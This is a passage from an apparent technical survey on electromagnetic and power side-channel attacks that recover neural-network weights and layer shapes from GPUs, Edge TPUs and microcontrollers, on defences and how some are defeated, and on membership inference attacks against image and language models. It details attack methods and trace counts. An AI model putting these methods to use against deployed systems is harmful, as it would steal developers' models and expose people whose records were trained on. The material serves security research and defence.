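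On the newer computer, the attack recovered 316 8-bit weights from the first layer, which needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. Shorter weights should be easier to guess individually, but this chip multiplies four pairs of numbers in one instruction and stores only the sum, so a stored result can depend on four weights at once, which gives 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who controls the input can set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affects the result. This is straightforward in the first layer. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to find pictures that produce zeros in the right places, and Horvath and colleagues didn't establish whether that works in practice.

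*Kraken*, by several of the same researchers, extends the attack to tensor cores, the circuits in newer GPUs that multiply blocks of numbers and that large networks depend on. It predicts the combined effect of the 16 results that use the same weight at the same moment, where *BarraCUDA* predicted the effect of one, so less of the radiation is left as noise. It also combines measurements from different moments in a run. An image network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture, so each weight is multiplied by many different inputs within a single trace.

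The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again with the three other inputs set to zero. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another. When the researchers combined three moments, the correct value of one weight ranked first after little more than 10,000 traces. They contrast their average with the millions of traces that *BarraCUDA* needed, but the *BarraCUDA* average for 8-bit weights on the same model of computer was also 300,000. The improvement is therefore smaller than this comparison suggests, although the tensor cores and a faster clock made the target harder to attack.

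### A language model from a metre away

All these attacks on GPUs require the attacker to place a probe close to the chip. *Kraken* also tested what an antenna can pick up from further away while a desktop GPU runs a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers could count the tokens the model generated, because each token's computation is easy to see in the signal.

Weights were much harder to recover. Each result the GPU stored was a sum of eight products, so the researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights and searched for the remaining one among 5,106 candidates. With the antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, they recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. They tried this on one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

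A random ranking would put the right value in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the radiation very probably depends on the weights. But the test recovered one weight out of three, and only with most of the answer supplied in advance. The attacker can't make up for this by choosing the inputs, as an attacker can with the image networks, because a language model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers from a table, and no prompt can set most of those numbers to zero. *Kraken* therefore concludes that exploiting the distant signal is not yet practical.

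Many developers adapt a freely available model using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The researchers suggest that an attacker who has the public model would need to extract only those additional weights. Each weight would still be just as hard to read, however, and the measurements taken at a distance were of weights in the public model, not LoRA weights.

### Layer shapes

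An attacker who wants the architecture has far fewer possibilities to choose among than one who wants the weights. Suppose a layer slides one kernel over an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A kernel of 3 by 3 weights fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions and requires nine multiplications in each, or 6,084 in total. A kernel of 5 by 5 fits in 576 positions and requires 14,400 multiplications. The larger kernel therefore more than doubles the number of multiplications, which changes the length and shape of the layer's entire section of the trace. The value of a weight, by contrast, changes only a few bits each time the chip uses it.

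The small number of options also makes complete profiling possible. An attacker can run every common kernel size on a practice device and record the result, but can't do the same for every 32-bit weight. Fillo and colleagues therefore had to group the products into 33 classes. Each class contains a huge number of values, so they needed many known inputs to narrow a class down to a weight. The attacker's task is simplest when the target is one of a few well-known networks. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, by the *BarraCUDA* researchers, covers 15 popular ones. Identifying one of 15 networks requires less than four bits of information, which is less than half the size of a single 8-bit weight.

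Such a profile can only return options that the attacker thought to include. Horváth and colleagues found that attacks on architecture usually assumed square kernels, a few common sizes and four activation functions. To test the assumption of square kernels, they measured a 1 by 4 kernel and a 2 by 2 kernel. The traces looked very similar, apart from a slight difference in timing. An attacker who had profiled only square kernels could easily mistake the 1 by 4 kernel for the 2 by 2 kernel, and would then try to recover weights for the wrong architecture.

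Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, worked with a much longer list. Their target was Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks on small devices and whose internal design Google hasn't published. They counted the following options for a single layer:

| Type of layer | What can vary | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Number and size of kernels, step size, treatment of the picture's edges, activation function | 432 |
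| Depthwise convolution, which treats each channel separately | Size of kernels, step size, treatment of edges, activation function | 48 |
| Pooling, which shrinks the picture | Window size, step size, treatment of edges, average or maximum | 48 |
| Fully connected | Number of neurons from 1 to 1,000, activation function | 5,000 |

A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, because they determine how much data it receives. A pooling layer with the same settings processes more data after a layer with 32 kernels than after one with eight. Profiling these 5,528 options individually is therefore not enough, and an attacker would have to profile combinations of layers in advance. With roughly 5,000 options per layer, two layers give 25 million combinations, and three give 125 billion.

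Kurian and colleagues avoided this by profiling during the attack. They first recorded a trace of the unknown network. Then they ran every option for the first layer on the chip, compared each recording with the beginning of that trace, and kept the closest match. They did the same for each later layer in turn. A network with 50 layers requires about 276,000 such comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible. The method was 99.91% accurate on networks that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, all widely used for recognising images. NC State, where the researchers work, says they disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

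They call their recordings templates, but the recordings are example signals that they match by correlation, without the model of the noise that a template in the 2002 sense would contain. The attack also assumes that the attacker can replace the unknown network with others on the same set-up. The attacker then uses the same chip for practice and attack, so the portability problem doesn't arise. If a manufacturer prevented customers from loading their own networks, the attacker would need a second chip that accepts them, and would have to find out whether its signals match those of the first.

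Some structure remained hard to see even on the same chip. In many modern networks, a layer combines the output of the layer before it with the output of a much earlier one. This step left a recognisable pattern in the trace, but the pattern looked the same when Kurian and colleagues changed which earlier layer supplied the second input.

SNATCH, which Sharma (2025) describes in the thesis *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, is the closest match to the classic two-stage attack. Sharma built a profile on a clone device and used it to attack a victim's device, identifying one layer at a time. The tests included architectures absent from the profiling data and traces from a different device, so they addressed portability directly, which *Guess My Weight* did not.

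A model's architecture is less valuable than its weights, but sometimes an attacker needs only the architecture. Horváth and colleagues point out that a developer may have deployed a well-known network with publicly available weights. An attacker who recognises the architecture can then download those weights and use them as a substitute for the deployed model.

### Defences

Designers can weaken the signal with shielding, disguise the data or disrupt the order of the computation. According to *Kraken*, a metal enclosure should completely block the paper's distant measurements, but an attacker who owns the device can open it. When Horvath and colleagues reported the *BarraCUDA* results to Nvidia, the company advised users to prevent physical access, which is difficult for a manufacturer whose customers take the product home.

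Masking hides each secret value by splitting it into random parts. Suppose a chip counts up to 15 and then starts again from 0, and the weight is 3. The chip can store the weight as 9 and 10, which add up to 19, or 3 after subtracting 16. For an input of 2, it computes 18 and 20, which add up to 38, or 6 after subtracting 32, the correct product. The chip chooses a new random split for every run. Each part by itself is a random number, so measuring only one reveals nothing about the weight.

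Splitting values into parts works well for multiplication and addition because the chip can process the parts separately. It is harder for an activation function such as ReLU, which depends on whether the total is negative, because neither part alone contains that information. An attacker can also combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles the different parts, a standard way of attacking masked ciphers. Designers can respond by using more parts, but the overhead grows with the square of the number of parts.

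Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run. With nine weights in a kernel, each one occupies a given position in only one run out of nine, so an attacker who looks at that position is measuring the wrong weight in most traces. Designers can also vary the chip's speed or use circuits that draw nearly the same power whatever the data. These measures require extra time, energy or chip area, which matters for a device that has to respond immediately, such as the computer in a car.

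Horvath and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead for 16-bit networks. A program normally starts its running total at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about 4.3 billion. This change isn't possible in the 8-bit networks they tested, which store the bias in a different format.

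In 2025 Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defence meant to reduce the network's computation instead of adding to it. It divides the pixels of the input image into important and unimportant ones. The first layer always processes the important pixels but skips each unimportant one with a set probability, such as one half. The network loses little accuracy, and the attacker no longer knows which products went into the running total. After ten unimportant pixels, there are 1,024 possible combinations. The skipping also shifts every later operation in time, so the traces no longer line up.

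Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) defeated this defence in *Double Strike*. The program has to check whether a pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. The three possible outcomes lead to different instructions, which leave patterns of different lengths and shapes in the trace. An attacker who recognises these patterns can work out which pixels the network processed in each run, line up the important operations and recover the weights with ordinary correlation.

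The researchers tested this on a small network with 8-bit weights, and targeted seven weights in each of five neurons. They used up to 50,000 traces in each experiment:

- without the defence, correlation recovered 34 of the 35 weights;
- with the defence in place, it recovered 3 of the 25 weights that belonged to important pixels;
- after the researchers had sorted the traces by pattern, it recovered 24 of those 25.

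The attack missed one weight, the same one that correlation had missed without the defence. It also unexpectedly recovered all ten weights of the unimportant pixels. The chip still leaked information about each weight while processing the next one, and each of these ten came just before an important weight.

The test gives only limited evidence about a complete attack, for two reasons. Ding and colleagues hadn't released their program, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They also assumed, for each weight, that the attacker had recovered all the earlier ones correctly. In a real attack, one wrong weight would affect later guesses.

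A more careful program could avoid the visible check for importance. Casalino and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough, because processing a pixel would still look different from skipping it. The important pixels are the ones the network never skips, so an attacker could identify them by comparing enough runs. The researchers described this attack but tested only the version with the visible check.

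## A simulated attempt to recover whole networks

The laboratory attacks on weights stopped after one or two layers, and some gave the attacker the correct values of all the earlier weights. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *BarraCUDA*, published an attempt to recover every layer of a trained network. The attacker had to build on their own earlier results, including any mistakes.

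The attack was simulated to avoid the difficulties of measuring a chip. A computer ran the target network on a set of pictures and calculated the Hamming weight of every partial sum, or its Hamming distance from the previous sum. The simulated attacker received these numbers without the noise that real traces always contain, so any failure must come from the network's arithmetic or the method of attack.

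The attacker knows the pictures and the architecture, and uses correlation without a profiling stage. To find the first weight, they try every 16-bit number between about −5 and 5, some 35,000 candidates, and keep the one whose predicted leakage correlates best with the traces. With this weight they calculate the next partial sum, find the next weight, and continue to the end of the layer. They then calculate the layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. A wrong weight therefore stays in every later calculation. (The researchers left out the numbers that rescale values between layers, which a real attacker would also need.)

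The main target was a small image classifier with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and roughly 550,000 weights stored as 16-bit numbers. It sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. Most of the attacker's pictures came from CIFAR-5M, a collection of five million similar images, and each picture produced one trace.

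### Exact recovery

The attack on the network still got some weights wrong with 150,000 traces, while a simulated attack on AES, also without noise, found the whole key with fewer than ten. The network attack recovered the first layer perfectly from relatively few traces, and errors in the last layer also disappeared quickly. Errors fell slowly in the second and fourth layers and in the wide layer before the last.

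Part of this gap comes from where the secrets are, not from arithmetic. The attack on AES targets the first step of the cipher, where the attacker knows the input and has to find 16 bytes. Those bytes are the whole key, so the attacker never has to go deeper. A network has new secret weights in every layer. The fair comparison is between the AES step and the network's first layer, which was also easy to attack.

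### Rounding

The 16-bit format has room for only 11 significant binary digits, or a little over three decimal digits, so the chip rounds the result of each calculation. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits, the weight is 1.13 and the input is 2. The product is 2.26. An attacker who tries the neighbouring weight, 1.14, predicts 2.28. Whether they can notice the difference depends on the running total to which the chip adds the product:

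| Running total | New total if the weight is 1.13 | New total if the weight is 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 5.36 | 5.38 |
| 52.0 | 54.26, which rounds to 54.3 | 54.28, which rounds to 54.3 |
| 4,000 | 4,002.26, which rounds to 4,000 | 4,002.28, which rounds to 4,000 |

When the running total is 52.0, the chip stores the same new total for both weights, so no measurement of that total can tell them apart, however precise. When the running total is 4,000, even a weight of 0.5 would give the same result. Multiplication alone can also have this effect. Twice 9.13 is 18.26 and twice 9.14 is 18.28, and both round to 18.3. This happens more often with weights whose leading digits are large, because their products need an extra digit.

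Qaiss and colleagues call such a coincidence a collision. Multiplication alone made neighbouring weights collide for about 25% of inputs on average. The rate was about 50% for the second weight in a kernel, whose product is added to a running total. It kept rising as the totals grew and approached 100% for the last weights of the widest layer.

A collision on one picture doesn't matter if another picture separates the two candidates. At a collision rate of 99.9%, only one picture in a thousand does, so 5,000 traces contain about five useful ones. Even in those traces, the attacker sees only a count of bits, and two different totals can have the same count. This happened less often with Hamming distance than with Hamming weight, and the attack needed fewer traces when the simulated chip leaked Hamming distance.

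### Less variety in deeper layers

To distinguish between the candidate values for a weight, the attacker needs the weight's input to vary. They can choose varied pictures for the first layer, but the inputs to a deep layer depend on how the earlier layers process those pictures. These inputs vary less than a cipher's intermediate data, which is scrambled until it looks random, because a classifier only has to label two cats as cats and discards most of what distinguishes them.

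Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme case in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the values in its last layer become almost identical for all pictures of the same class. Their result concerns only the last layer, but Qaiss and colleagues saw a loss of variety throughout the deeper layers of larger networks. Some weights there received so few different inputs that the attack didn't identify them even with many more traces.

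The choice of pictures therefore matters. Random pixels led to more errors than photographs in nearly every layer, and the difference was largest in the deep layers. From the fifth layer on, photographs that the network classified badly also worked less well than others. The researchers suspect that the pictures a network was trained to handle produce more varied values in its deep layers.

Testing an attack on a network with random weights can make the attack look weaker on deep layers than it is. Earlier studies, including *BarraCUDA*, often used such untrained networks. Qaiss and colleagues gave their small classifier random weights in two ways and attacked each version with 10,000 traces. From the fourth or fifth layer on, every recovered weight was wrong. In one version, the values grew until they exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and in the other they shrank towards zero.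 In both cases, the inputs to the deep layers stopped varying. The attack got much further into the trained network.

This also corrects an expectation in *BarraCUDA*, where Horvath and colleagues wrote that the number of traces shouldn't rise with more layers, because their attack made no assumptions about a layer's inputs. But correlation needs those inputs to vary.

### A working copy

An attacker who only wants a network that works can tolerate errors. With Hamming distance, 5,000 traces were enough for a copy of the small classifier that was as accurate as the original. With Hamming weight it took 20,000. The researchers then attacked two larger and better-known image classifiers, using Hamming distance:

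| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | about 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | about 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | not achieved with 200,000 |

The copies work because rounding removes many small errors. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example settles on 1.14 when the true weight is 1.13. If the running total is 52.0, the new total rounds to 54.3 in both cases, so the error is gone before the next weight is used. The same rounding hides the right weight from the attacker. In one test, the researchers changed one weight in a kernel of 576 to the nearest neighbouring value. Within a few more additions, the partial sums were identical to the originals for over 80% of inputs.

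The activation function removes other errors, which a cipher would not tolerate. ReLU turns both −0.3 and −0.4 into zero, so an error that leaves a negative number negative has no effect. Convolutions and pooling increased the share of wrong values passing through the network, while ReLU and the rescaling steps reduced it.

The copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were clearly worse than the one made with 5,000, because the attack had reversed the sign of every weight behind one of the ten logits. All inputs to the last layer are zero or positive, so reversing all these signs changes little except the sign bit. With Hamming weight, this mostly adds or subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect correlation. With Hamming distance, the change cancels out. Both copies consistently misclassified one class of picture. An attacker can find this mistake with a few labelled pictures and reverse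 the signs again.

Matching the original's accuracy is a fairly weak test of a stolen copy, since anyone with the labelled pictures in CIFAR-10 can train their own classifier. The researchers also used the copies to design small changes to pictures that would make the original misclassify them. The copy from 5,000 traces was about as useful for this as the original itself, and more useful than a substitute trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the attack had captured something particular to the original.

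Until VGG-11, the attacker had used only one fixed position of each kernel on the picture. In deep layers that position often contained zeros for almost every picture, and the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces. It succeeded once the attacker chose, for each weight, the position where the inputs varied most. Many weights in the second-to-last layer were still wrong, because each has only one input, and some of those inputs were always zero. A weight that is always multiplied by zero doesn't affect the power draw, but it doesn't affect the network's answers either.

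The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. The attempt took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. The researchers stopped there because of the cost, but a company that wanted the network could easily pay several times as much. So their failure with 200,000 traces is not evidence that an attack with a million would fail.

A partial recovery can still be useful. The attacker can tell where recovery fails because the best candidate for a weight no longer stands out. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the remaining ones on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

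Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with network depth. They tested three networks and couldn't copy one of them, which is too little evidence to establish a curve, especially as the networks also differ in width and design. The trace counts for individual layers of VGG-11 are better evidence. Approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed about 300,000, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Either the growth slows, or the later layers tolerate more errors.

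### Adding realistic noise

The figures above assume perfect traces. The researchers also added random noise to the simulated traces of the small classifier. When the standard deviation of the noise was four times the effect of one bit, recovering a working copy took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as before. At eight times the effect it took about 400,000, and at sixteen times 800,000 were too few.

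The paper also describes this growth as exponential, but the first two results don't show that. An attacker who averages traces would expect to need four times as many when the noise doubles, but here the number of traces only doubled.

To find out how much noise a real GPU produces, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the conditions of *BarraCUDA*. They used the same type of network with random weights and inputs, took 12.24 million traces, and gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. They then adjusted the noise until the attack succeeded about as often as it had in the laboratory. This happened when the noise was 850 times the effect of one bit, where the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second.

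They attacked a trained version of the network, EfficientNet-B0, with the same noise and number of traces. The attacker now used real photographs and had to rely on the weights already recovered. The attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.74% of the second layer's. It did similarly on the small classifier, recovering 38.3% of the first layer.

The fall from 85.76% to 33.9% could have several causes, because the researchers changed the weights, the pictures and the treatment of mistakes together. The noise level is also an estimate. It covers everything that made the laboratory attack harder than the simulation, including traces that didn't line up, and it describes one measurement method on one small computer. But recovery of the first layer was still incomplete at noise levels well below 850, so the attack would still fail if the estimate were moderately too high.

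### One weight in 171 traces

These results don't contradict *Guess My Weight*, in which 171 traces were enough to recover all 32 bits of a weight in 99% of trials. Most of the difference in trace counts comes from noise. Fillo and colleagues combined five moments in each trace, and at the first of them the noise was only two to three times as large as the effect of one bit. Noise of 850 times that effect is roughly 280 to 425 times worse. Averaging reduces noise with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need about 80,000 to 180,000 times as many, or between 14 and 31 million instead of 171. The hardest weights in *BarraCUDA* took up to 20 million. This estimate uses only one of the five moments, though, and the two attacks differ in too many other ways for the close match to mean much.

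The weight's position also helped. For the first weight of the first layer, the running total starts at zero, so adding the product causes no rounding. There are no earlier mistakes to affect the recovery, and no earlier layers have reduced the variety of the inputs. Qaiss and colleagues also recovered the first layer without errors when there was no noise.

The first weight is harder to recover than the others in one respect. The strongest wrong candidates in *Guess My Weight* were the true weight divided by a power of two. Such candidates usually give quite different digits once the chip adds the product to a running total, but the first product has no running total to be added to. In the first layer of the small classifier, the true first weight and the closest such candidate gave the same Hamming weight for 21% of inputs and differed by one for 78%. Correlation responds only to variation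 between traces, so it can hardly detect a difference that is usually one.

A template has an advantage here because it records the signal level for each class. An attacker with a good template can use even a constant difference, so profiling should help with the rivals that Fillo and colleagues had the most trouble with. However, the signal level shifted when Choudary and Kuhn changed boards or measured the same board twice, so this advantage may not carry over to another board.

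### Attacks outside the simulation

In the simulation without noise, the attacker already knows the exact formula for the leakage, so profiling the same leakage would add nothing. No profile of the stored total can separate two weights that produce the same total. But real chips may leak more than the simulation allows for, because one bit can contribute more to the signal than another and a chip may reveal a product before rounding it. The results apply to an attacker who correlates traces with the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of partial sums, and other attackers may do better.

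The simulated attacker also ignores most of each trace. The first layer of the small classifier uses every weight at about a thousand positions in each picture, and the attacker looks at only one of those uses. *Kraken* had already reduced the number of traces needed by combining a few such uses. It still describes recovering a full model as a challenge, mainly because of the computation needed for so many weights.

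*Kraken* gives another reason for caution, because the rounding results don't apply unchanged to hardware like the GPU in its long-distance experiment. The language model there has 16-bit weights, but the GPU adds up their products in a 32-bit format. The weights and their inputs each have eight significant binary digits, so a product has at most 16. The 32-bit format holds 24, so the products need no rounding, and neighbouring weights collide much less often during the addition. Noise and loss of variety would remain.

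Many devices use whole numbers instead, and Qaiss and colleagues leave open whether those networks are easier to attack. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and whole-number arithmetic doesn't round every time it adds a product. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated attack on an 8-bit version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. The recovered network's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original's.

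That result suggests that whole numbers do help, but its assumptions favour the attacker. Jap and colleagues let the attacker observe the product of each weight and its input separately, whereas the newer computer in *BarraCUDA* revealed only sums of four products. Jap and colleagues also modelled chips on which some bits leak more than others, and considered an attacker who had learned each bit's contribution by profiling. Such a profile could in principle distinguish between the weights 3 and 6 in the first whole-number example, because doubling a product moves its ones to different bits, which changes the signal if those bits leak differently.

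A quite different attack has already copied complete networks from a microcontroller. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) use the chip's radiation only to tell whether a neuron's total is positive or negative when it reaches the ReLU step, not to read partial sums. They look for inputs at which the total is exactly zero.

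The two-input neuron with weights 3 and 1 and a bias of −4 shows why this is useful. Its total is zero for the inputs 1 and 1, and also for the inputs 0 and 4. Any weights and bias that fit both cases must be in the ratio 3 : 1 : −4. The attacker doesn't learn whether the true values are 3, 1 and −4 or twice as large, but the next layer can make up for the difference.

The attack needs no profiling device. Coqueret and colleagues sort the traces into two groups by similarity, much as the attack on typing grouped keystrokes by sound. They don't need to know at first which group is which. They recover the network one layer at a time, except for the last layer, which they train on the original network's answers.

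The researchers measured success by fidelity, the share of inputs for which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. Fidelity was 93.2% for a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and 88.4% for a shortened version of MobileNetV1, an image classifier designed for small devices. When they altered pictures to fool the copies, over 95% also fooled the originals.

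An attacker can therefore fully copy some networks that run on simple chips, even without a profile. Coqueret and colleagues tested networks that calculate with 32- or 64-bit numbers, and this precision makes it easier to find the exact point where a total reaches zero. They didn't test the 16-bit arithmetic or the noisy, parallel GPUs that made the simulated attack fail.

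## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a record was in a model's training data, relies on profiling more than most attacks on weights do. Attacks on weights can often do without a profile because the weights never change and the attacker can measure them millions of times. An attacker looking for a patient's record has much less to measure. They can show the record to the model and read its answer, but they learn little from it unless they know how similar models behave when trained with and without that record.

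The signal is the model's confidence. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer for each training record, so the model tends to be slightly more confident about those records than about others. Confidence is part of the model's intended output, not a side channel, but the attacker can analyse it the same way as a power reading.

### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models to learn what this difference in confidence looks like. A shadow model imitates the target, but the attacker trains it and so knows which records were in its training data. In the profiling stage, the attacker runs several shadow models on records from their training data and on other records, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. In the attack stage, the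 attacker gives the classifier the target's output for the record in question.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on services from Google and Amazon that trained models on customers' data without revealing what kind of model they used. The attacker couldn't copy an unknown architecture but could have the same service train the shadow models, which is close to buying a duplicate chip. On models trained with 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, where guessing would give 50%. It still reached 90% for Google when the attacker had no similar data and trained the shadow models on artificial records made by querying the target.

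Later work cast doubt on how much the shadow models contributed. *ML-Leaks* (2018) simplified the attack to require only one shadow model and no knowledge of the target's structure. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) used no shadow models at all. Its attacker answers "member" whenever the target's error on a record is below a fixed threshold, and this came surprisingly close to the accuracy of the original attack.

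In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure. They tried the threshold attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, and the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training data, which does no harm to anyone.

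"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" proposed judging an attack by the share of members it finds when its false-positive rate is fixed at a low value such as 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members. By this measure, the threshold attack found no members in CIFAR-10, and the attack by Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% of the members.

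### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold fails because records differ in difficulty. A model may have high confidence on a clear photograph of a ship even if it never trained on that photograph, and low confidence on a blurred one even if it did. Carlini and colleagues therefore build a separate profile for each record.

The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. They ask each one about the record and convert its confidence $p$ in the right answer into a score, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A confidence of 95% becomes a score of about 3, and 98% becomes about 4. On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker only has to estimate a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each group. They then take the target's score and calculate

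$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{in})}{p(s \mid \text{out})}, \qquad p(s \mid k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_k^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

The second expression is the 2002 template formula for a trace with a single reading, where the covariance matrix is just the variance $\sigma_k^2$. As with templates, no other test finds more members at a given false-positive rate, provided the attacker knows the true distributions.

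| | Template attack | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice system | A duplicate chip | Shadow models |
| Classes | Values of a key byte | In and out |
| Measurement | Power at several moments | Confidence about the record |
| One profiling example | One trace | One complete training run |
| Source of the noise | The chip and the measurement, new in every trace | Training, fixed once the target exists |
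| Use of the profile | Any trace from that type of chip | One record |

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 3 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the target's score is 5. This is one standard deviation from the first mean and two from the second, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{-0.5}/e^{-2} = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1 in favour of membership.

A score of 5 is weak evidence of membership if the attacker has to avoid false accusations, because about 2.3% of non-members would also score above 5. Keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% requires a threshold of 6.09, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean for non-members. Only 1.8% of members score that high. If half of the candidates are members, about 95% of the attacker's accusations are correct, but that falls to about 16% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member.

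With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. For a small language model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences, they found 1.4%. Without shadow models, even the best version of the threshold attack found only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 members, no better than chance.

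Some records are much easier to detect than others. In one experiment, mislabeled pictures added to the training data were easy to detect, because a model is unlikely to give a wrong label with confidence unless it trained on that label. The average detection rate across all records can therefore hide a high risk for people whose records are unusual.

### Only one training run

A template attacker with several traces adds up their log-likelihoods, and the noise averages out because each trace has its own. Repeating a question to a model doesn't average out the noise that training adds to the score. That noise comes from chance factors such as the random starting weights, the order of the records and the choice of the other records, which are all fixed before the attacker asks the first question.

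Suppose the score is the class mean plus a training error with variance $\sigma_T^2$ and a query error with variance $\sigma_Q^2$, which might come from noise that the provider adds to its answers. The average of $m$ queries has the variance

$$\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{m}$$

More queries reduce only the second term. In the worked example, the whole standard deviation of 1 comes from training, so a non-member that scores 5 by chance will score 5 on every query. An attacker who could average scores from ten targets with independent training errors would find about 53% of members at the same false-positive rate, but there is normally only one target.

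The attacker can identify slightly more members by also querying the model with altered versions of each record. Image classifiers often train on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, and their outputs for these copies differ. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found 5.6% of members with one query, 7.5% with two, and 8.4% with either 18 or 162. The extra queries are like extra moments within one trace rather than extra traces. The attacker on RC4 was similarly limited, with only one run of the shuffle to measure.

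### When the shadow models don't match

The portability problem arises here too, because the attacker may not know how the developer trained the target. Carlini and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch:

- shadow models trained on entirely different pictures from the same source worked as well as before;
- pictures from another source made the attack find fewer members at low false-positive rates;
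- using a different but related architecture reduced the share of members found in one test from 5% to 4%;
- a wrong guess about how the developer had altered the training pictures did the most harm.

These losses are small compared with those of templates on chips, which could fail completely when moved to another copy of the same microcontroller. One likely reason is that the attacker profiles several shadow models, each trained separately, so the profile already includes the variation between training runs. Hanley and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by building templates from 19 smart cards instead of one.

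### Language models

An attacker can train 256 CIFAR-10 classifiers because each takes only six minutes, but training even one large language model can cost more than an attacker could spend. The attacker also needs text that resembles the developer's training data, which *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes is hard to assemble at that scale. Most attacks on language models have therefore not used shadow models, and many performed little better than guessing.

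In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out whether the missing shadow models were to blame. The models had the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The largest had about a billion weights, and the largest experiment used roughly 100 million texts from the web. Most attacks used 128 shadow models, 64 of which had trained on any given text. They trained each target model on about 20 tokens per weight and showed it each text once, as is common in large training runs.

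They mainly report the AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Weights in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. In the worked example, with means of 3 and 4, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to finding only 1.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so an AUC below 0.7 leaves little hope of identifying individual texts. A larger profile wouldn't have helped much, since doubling the number of shadow models trained on a text, from 128 to 256, raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

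Repetition made a bigger difference. The attack's AUC against a model with 44 million weights was 0.620 when the model trained once on a full set of texts, and 0.744 when it trained twice on half of them. The table shows no steady trend with model size, so it is a poor basis for predicting results for models a thousand times larger.

Hayes and colleagues also directly measured how chance in training affects the attack. They trained 127 copies of the 302-million-weight model on the same half a million texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order, and attacked each copy with the same shadow models. The AUC was stable at about 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the attacks split about evenly between "member" and "non-member" on 18.4% of the members. An attacker sees only one copy, so they can't tell which of their correct answers were lucky.

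### One document and many

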